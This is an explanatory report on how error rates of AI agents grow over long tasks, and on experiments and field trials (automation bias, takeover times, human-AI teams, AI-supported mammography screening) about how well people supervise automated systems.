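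Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the text grew longer, whatever it contained, or because the models were reacting to their own mistakes. They replaced the models' earlier answers in the context with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

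Length alone was mostly not a problem for larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Models trained to reason step by step before answering did not get worse. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

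The researchers then gave reasoning models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the result as an error rate, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
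| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

Several generations of models have followed the ones tested, and the test is artificial. A payment agent has to decide what to do as well as do it, and a sensible designer would give it a calculator for the sums. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

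Error rates may also rise abruptly. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave leading models repetitive tasks such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule and adding whole numbers. If the error rate per item were a constant e, the chance of a perfect output of N items would be about exp(−eN). The actual chance fell faster than that as N grew, and accuracy collapsed around a certain length, which depended on the model and the task. A manager who finds an agent faultless on batches of 50 invoices therefore can't assume that it will do nearly as well on batches of 500.

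### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that avoided long model runs by splitting a task into single steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained only the rules, the strategy and the current position, so old mistakes could not accumulate in the context. MAKER repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

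The arithmetic explains why this can work. If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.8% and k at 3, a step goes wrong about eight times in a billion, so the whole run has about a 99% chance of being free of errors. Without voting, the same model would make roughly 2,100 errors over the run.

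The calculation depends on errors being independent, as with any redundant system. The paper reports that a few steps needed far more rounds of voting than the others, which suggests that the model repeatedly erred at some positions. Its errors still varied enough for the right answer to win each time.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting on complete answers to long additions gave only marginal gains. If most of those answers contain a mistake somewhere, the correct answer may not have a majority. MAKER removed each mistake before the next step could build on it. This was possible because every step was tiny and had one right answer, and because the researchers had supplied the strategy. Reading an amount from an invoice is a step of this kind, but deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a higher price is acceptable is not, and ten votes on it may all rest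 on the same misunderstanding.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the half-life model

METR measures longer and more varied work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, has AI agents attempt it several times and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one thousand-hour task, so a day's invoices count as many short tasks, provided that each invoice is separate from the others.

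A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The difference was greater for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 50% horizon on the original set of 170 tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured at that point, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

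The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple model that predicts a much smaller difference. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is:

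success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Under the constant-failure-rate model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322h, where h is the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about 93 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, the constant-failure-rate model predicts a success rate of 94%, while METR's curve gives 80%.

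Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many parts, all of which have to succeed, and that agents seldom recover from an earlier mistake. In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

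| Way of estimating the 80% horizon | Result for a 50% horizon of 289 minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes |
| The four- to sixfold difference found in 2025 | 48 to 72 minutes |
| Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes |

The choice of curve matters more at the high success rates an accounts department needs. At 99% success, a constant failure rate gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about four minutes, while Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 gives 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

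### Easy tasks, hard tasks and noise

If the failure rate fell over time, an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it had understood the problem by then or set up tests that catch its mistakes. But METR's curve compares separate tasks of different lengths and does not follow the same task as it gets longer.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is about three hours, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the actual value is 40 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. People show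 an even flatter curve than agents, with k at about 0.37. This might mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, but it might equally reflect a mixture of more and less able people.

Zhao proves that no curve like METR's, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within a task. Repeated runs can help show whether the rate changes. If it is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, so the curve for double successes is the ordinary curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. The shift is larger if the failure rate falls during the task and smaller if it rises.

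When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, no model showed a shift clearly larger than one doubling. For the five strongest models on the original tasks, including Claude Opus 4.5, the shift was clearly smaller. This suggests that the failure rate rises with task length, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion. But on the newer set of tasks, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. It also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Zhao is the preprint's only author and states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The preprint's negative result, that horizon curves alone can't show a decline, is more secure.

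Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that its curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, the curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To show the size of the effect, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success in the results of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

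Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found almost no increase between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. The 27-minute figure falls within this range, where success hardly depends on task length, so a slight change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon a long way.

These explanations can all be partly right. An agent that can do half of all five-hour tasks may still fail on a surprising number of ten-minute ones. Failures on easy tasks are the most troubling for the clerk, because she has the least reason to expect them.

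### METR's later figures

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes, with a wide 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. In January, METR (2026) measured the model again on a larger set of 228 tasks and got 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two sets, although the model was supposed to be the same. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

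Long tasks are the main difficulty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other times are estimates, and METR thinks most are within a factor of four of the true value. Correcting for such errors might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. Leaving out the published tasks reduces it from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few of those tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

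The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A payment agent that clicks through an accounting program is doing work closer to operating a computer by sight.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When the models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator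 Ramez Naam argues that time horizons at 80% success for real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

### Correcting their own mistakes

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which ones were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. They pointed out that some earlier studies had reported better results by using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

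A model that reviews its own answers can lower its accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers from GPT-4, 955 were right and 45 were wrong. A review that corrected 15 of the wrong answers would still have lowered the score if it had spoiled 16 of the right ones. To improve its answers, a model needs some way to tell which ones are wrong.

Training has since improved this ability. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach a Gemini model to revise its answers to mathematics problems. A second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with rewards for answers that software could check, and it began to revisit earlier steps in its written reasoning.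 In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1 completed more than a hundred. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for models trained to reason, at least on problems whose answers software can check.

Agents have also become better at reacting to failure. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 GPT-4 model and 32 by the later reasoning model o1. The older model tended to repeat an action that had not worked, while the newer one more often tried something else, usually in response to an error message or a failed test.

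Without such a signal, recovery is less certain. Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models a request in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Average performance dropped by 39%, and the models often committed to a wrong assumption early and did not recover. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same difficulty. Even the reasoning models that escaped self-conditioning were not necessarily correcting their errors. Sinha and colleagues read these models' reasoning and found that they did not refer back to their earlier answers. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so a model could keep an early error from causing new ones and still leave it in the total.

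External checks can provide the feedback a model lacks when it reviews its own work. A programming agent can run its code, and a payment agent can compare the supplier's account number with the master file or recalculate the total. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works well when reliable external feedback is available, but found little evidence that it works when models are only prompted to look again. Correction that relies on an external check isn't strictly self-correction by the model, but if the designer builds the check into the agent, the system as a whole can correct an error before the clerk sees it.

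Like a memory code, such a check covers only the errors its designer expected. If the master file was already changed because of a forged letter, the account numbers match and the agent has no reason to look again.

### Whether to call it fatigue

When an AI agent makes more mistakes at the end of a long session than at the beginning, as a tired clerk does, calling the problem "fatigue" suggests the wrong remedy.

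If a manager pauses the agent overnight and resumes the same session in the morning, the model receives the same text and is as likely to make an error as it was the evening before. The clerk comes back rested and remembers most of what she learned the day before. The agent recovers when someone clears its context, which takes a moment but also removes everything it has learned about the batch and not saved in a file.

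The decline also depends on what the session contains. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, performance fell more after a history full of errors than after a correct history of the same length, which hardly affected the large models. Reasoning removed the effect of past errors, although it made the model do more work per step. If the decline came from exhaustion, that extra work should have made it worse.

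Psychologists attribute the vigilance decrement to boredom or depletion, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in AI systems. "Context degradation" is a more useful term than "fatigue" because it directs attention to the length of the session, the similar items in it and the mistakes already made. For the payment agent, this suggests starting a new session for every invoice and passing on only the details that a person or program has checked.

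## Experiments with people supervising machines

Even an agent that starts a new session for every invoice will make some mistakes, and the accounts department relies on the clerk to catch them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this kind of job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to an operator, who had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Like Fitts and colleagues in 1951, she argued that people monitor such systems badly and lose the practice they need to take over.

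### Bainbridge's argument

An experienced operator changes a plant's output with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target, and someone who has spent years only watching an automatic plant may do the same. Such a person also tends to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

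The operator's knowledge suffers too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator who suddenly has to take over an automatic plant can't do. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual work, which later operators would never acquire. In the accounts department, a clerk who joined after the agent arrived and has never matched an invoice herself would lack those skills.

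She thought the vigilance decrement made it impossible for a person to keep watching effectively for rare faults. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, even an attentive operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the computer may have replaced him because his judgement wasn't good enough.

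Bainbridge reasoned mostly from existing studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and ran no experiment for the paper. Psychologists have since tested several parts of her argument.

### Machines that never vary

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people watch a machine less carefully when its reliability stays the same. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and the participant had to notice the rest and press a key within ten seconds.

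For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. After four blocks, participants whose computer varied were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose computer was constant caught far fewer, and their detection rate stayed low for as long as the computer was running.

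The computers in both conditions caught 11.5 malfunctions per block on average, so the difference came from the people. People in the constant condition did not perform significantly differently whether the computer missed two malfunctions per block or seven. This suggests that having more to find did not make people more alert, although the subgroups were small. The researchers attributed the difference to complacency, in which people form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it.

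For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. People who had worked with the constant computer improved but did not catch up with the others, although both groups had done equally well by hand during training.

The word "complacency" may be a little unfair. The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so neglecting the gauges was partly a sensible use of attention. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This suggests that a clerk who approves payments while answering suppliers' emails is more likely to miss an error than one who only approves payments. It doesn't refute Bainbridge, because her operators might wait months for a failure and these participants never waited long.

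Another experiment in the 1992 report is relevant to loss of skill. Participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the computer for ten, then took it back, and repeated this cycle four times. They showed no significant loss when they took over, which shows that frequent changes of control need not be harmful in themselves. Ten minutes is much too short for a practised skill to fade, however, so the experiment can't show what happens to an operator after a year. While the computer was in charge, participants noticed only 25% to 50% of the deviations deliberately introduced into its work, depending on the task.

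### Omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied what people do when a computer gives them advice. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and was very reliable but not perfect. Both groups could also read the instruments.

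The participants with the aid made two kinds of error:

- An error of omission is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. The clerk makes one if the agent fails to flag a duplicate invoice and she pays it twice.
- An error of commission is following the aid's advice although other evidence contradicts it. The clerk makes one if she approves a new bank account while a letter in the file gives the old one.

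The group without the aid did better. Aviation Today reported that the response rate with the aid was far below that of people who relied only on their instruments. The aid had apparently replaced the participants' own checks instead of adding to them.

The participants were students, but in 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had found similar errors among professional pilots in a simulator.

In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make errors of commission and omission. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One plausible reason is that a recommendation gives a trained person something specific to check, whereas she has no reason to start looking when the machine reports nothing. Warning the payment clerk to double-check the agent's proposals might therefore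 do little to catch duplicate invoices that the agent doesn't flag.

### Better routine work, worse failures

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see how the "degree of automation" affects people. The stages of work are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes over a later stage or does more within one stage.

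With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and people's workload fell. When the automation failed, however, people performed worse and knew less about the current situation. These problems were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For example, an agent makes this move when it proposes a payment instead of only highlighting a mismatch between an invoice and its purchase order.

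Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that more automation raises the share of routine payments handled correctly from 95% to 99%, but lowers the share of agent failures that the clerk catches from 80% to 50%. If all errors are equally harmful, more automation reduces the total harm as long as the agent fails on fewer than about 12% of payments. If a missed failure is ten times as harmful as a routine error, the limit is about 1.3%.

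Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning question whether the pattern applies to professional work. In 2020 they reported that they had not found the predicted trade-off when licensed operators worked in a realistic nuclear simulator. These operators had years of training and worked in crews, which may protect them from losses that appear in a simple laboratory task. A clerk who supervises an agent alone after a morning's instruction is probably more like the laboratory participants.

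### Retaking control of a car

Experiments with automated cars can time a human takeover to a fraction of a second. In a typical experiment, the driver sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. The simulator then signals the driver to take over, and researchers measure the time until the driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off.

Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device, when they were looking away from the road, and when the signal to take over was only visual. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so a real first takeover may be slower than this average.

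Drivers also take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers do so at their own pace, which took them from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and about 6 when they had been reading.

A driver who has taken back the wheel from an automated system may not yet be in full control. In a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

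| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First response, average of 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 90 metres |
| First response, slowest driver without urgency | 26 seconds | 870 metres |
| Return to steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.2 to 1.3 kilometres |

Urgency makes people respond sooner but can make their responses worse. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally less well. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators who have to act quickly do so on minimal information. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

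The clerk's job is easier than the driver's because a payment can usually wait for her. If the agent instead pays automatically unless she vetoes the payment within 30 seconds, she may find the right button in time but is unlikely to work out what went wrong.

### Comparing the pair with its better member

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed experiments on whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and both together, which left 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

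Each result was expressed as Hedges' g so that tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and reading medical images could be compared. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
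| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its agent improves the clerk's work, even when the agent would make fewer errors without her. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

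Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks. The table also includes a calculation that assumes the person and the AI make errors independently, and that the pair is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong.

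| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Both together | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of them is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of these the pair must settle correctly to equal its better member | 69% | 61% |
| Share it did settle correctly | 60% | 86% |

Using only the better performer would have been right for the hotel reviews, where involving people lowered accuracy by four points. For the bird images, it would have been nine points less accurate than combining people and the AI, because people knew when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

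If so, supervision becomes harder as agents improve. For example, if the agent is right on 99% of payments and the clerk, working alone, is right on 95%, then on the same assumptions she has to settle 84% of their disagreements correctly just to match the agent. In most of those disagreements, this means accepting that she made the mistake.

The average loss doesn't mean that the accounts department should remove the clerk. In nearly all the pairs in the analysis, the AI advised and the person decided. The results also varied enormously between experiments. The baseline tends to be slightly too high because it is the better of two measured scores, which may have been high partly by luck. Vaccaro and colleagues add that accuracy may be the wrong measure where a few errors are very expensive.

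Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and costs the company 200,000 euros, an average loss of 20 euros per payment. A clerk who stops half of these frauds saves 10 euros per payment. If she also wrongly delays one correct payment in 50, at a cost of 20 euros each, that costs the company 0.40 euros per payment. She is well worth employing even though she makes many more errors than she prevents.

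### Learning when to trust the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither an AI system's explanations nor its stated confidence made a significant difference. Many researchers had hoped that these would help people decide when to trust the system. Berger, Burton and colleagues think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). They reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

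When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and machine together tended to do better than the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better one alone (g = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust.

This result is tentative. The 95% interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the pair may not have gained at all. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so those with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

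Feedback is also easier to provide in a laboratory than in an accounts department. The clerk may not learn that she paid a forged invoice until the real supplier complains two months later. If she approves a slightly inflated price, she may never find out. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, so she could supervise the agent for years without getting much better at it.

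The experiments in Vaccaro's analysis mostly predate the widespread use of large language models. In an experiment with such models, first reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people invented medical situations and asked them which condition might be responsible and what to do next. Without a human user, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people in a control group, who used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important details, and others did not pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.

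Once again, people and models together did much worse than the better of the two alone. But these people were asking for advice, whereas the clerk checks an agent that reads the invoice for itself. The models also date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with the models of 2026. The gap could narrow if better models ask for the missing details, or widen if they only become more accurate on their own.

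*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI extends the older research on automation without invalidating it. If a neural network controls the heating in a house, for example, the residents may find it hard to predict when the heater will switch on. An ordinary automatic system could cause the same difficulty, but the network's opacity makes it worse. The argument is plausible for complacency and automation bias, which depend on how people respond to a machine that is usually right. It is weaker for specific numbers, such as the 20 minutes after which Parasuraman's participants began to differ substantially.

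### Dividing one task

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole decision. The Fitts list suggests giving each the parts it does better, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance. On average, the pairs did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

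In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of dividing a task between a person and a robot arm. The arm held a polishing tool over a screen, and the 26 participants had to remove three dark rectangles, which stood for surface damage, by placing the tool on them and pressing down. Pressing on an undamaged area created new damage. Either the person or the robot could control the tool's position, and either could control its force. Each participant tried all four arrangements.

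| Position | Force | Performance | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Baseline | High autonomy |
| Person | Robot | No better than the baseline; less new damage than in the reverse split | Most useful and satisfying; autonomy somewhat lower |
| Robot | Person | No better than the baseline | Most frustrating; autonomy much lower |
| Robot | Robot | Fastest | Lowest workload; low autonomy and engagement |

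Mol and colleagues based their prediction on the 1951 list, according to which people are better at perception and judgement and machines are better at applying smooth, exact force. As they predicted, people did better when they guided the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed. Both arrangements took about the same time, but the reversed one caused more new damage.

Neither split, however, was faster or more accurate than the person working alone. The benefits of the Fitts-style split were lower physical effort and higher satisfaction. A factory might well want these, since years of pressing a heavy tool against metal can injure people, but they aren't the better performance that the list seems to imply.

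Assigning each part to the better performer would have given both parts to the robot. It was the fastest, though partly because the researchers had tuned it close to what a person can physically achieve and had programmed it with the position of the damage. The person only watched and pressed a button when the robot strayed, which the researchers made it do at fixed points to keep the task engaging. Participants reported little autonomy in this role but rated the arrangement about as acceptable as working by hand. Each person completed only five short trials of it, so they had no time to become bored or lose a skill.

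Participants' autonomy depended more on the kind of control they gave up than on how much of the task the robot did. Giving the robot control of position reduced their autonomy far more than giving it control of force, perhaps because whoever guides the tool decides where to work next. The size of the difference is uncertain because the scale was new and not fully validated, and 22 of the 26 participants were men.

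The payment clerk could divide her work with the agent in a similar way. She might decide which invoices to query and what evidence to seek, while the agent retrieves documents and compares the figures. If the agent instead chose the cases and left her to confirm the amounts, she would be in a position like that of the participants who had to press wherever the robot took them.

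## Studies of supervised systems in everyday use

In most experiments on supervision, participants know that errors are coming and that the session will soon end. Studies of everyday work avoid both problems because they observe people doing their real jobs, such as examining patients or delivering software. But nobody plants errors in everyday work, so researchers need another way to find out what a supervisor missed.

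### One radiologist or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial of whether AI can replace much of the second reading. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists without AI.

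The AI gave each examination in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

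The same sixteen radiologists read images from both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Differences in skill between radiologists are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
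| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Cancers that appear between screenings are the best available count of what screening missed, though some grow too fast for any earlier examination to find. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and found 12% fewer of these cancers in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly could. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced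 "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is correct as a count. But the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, so whether AI reduces these cancers is still open.

Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared between screenings, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. It rises with every additional cancer found, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found some reassurance in the fact that the mildest kind of early cancer in the milk ducts, which often leads to unnecessary treatment, accounted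 for only three cases in each group.

MASAI mainly provides evidence on precision, in the sense of correct decisions, and on decision speed, although the researchers counted readings rather than minutes. Radiologists had fewer images to read, which may have reduced fatigue, but the published counts don't separate the start of a session from its end.

The trial tested a complete arrangement, so it can't separate the benefits of the scores, the marks and the different staffing. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Without AI, radiologists find about one cancer in every 200 women, and people tend to miss signals that rare. A score of 10 means the next image is much more likely than usual to show a cancer. The radiologists still used their own judgement. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false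 alarm, and they recalled only 39% of them.

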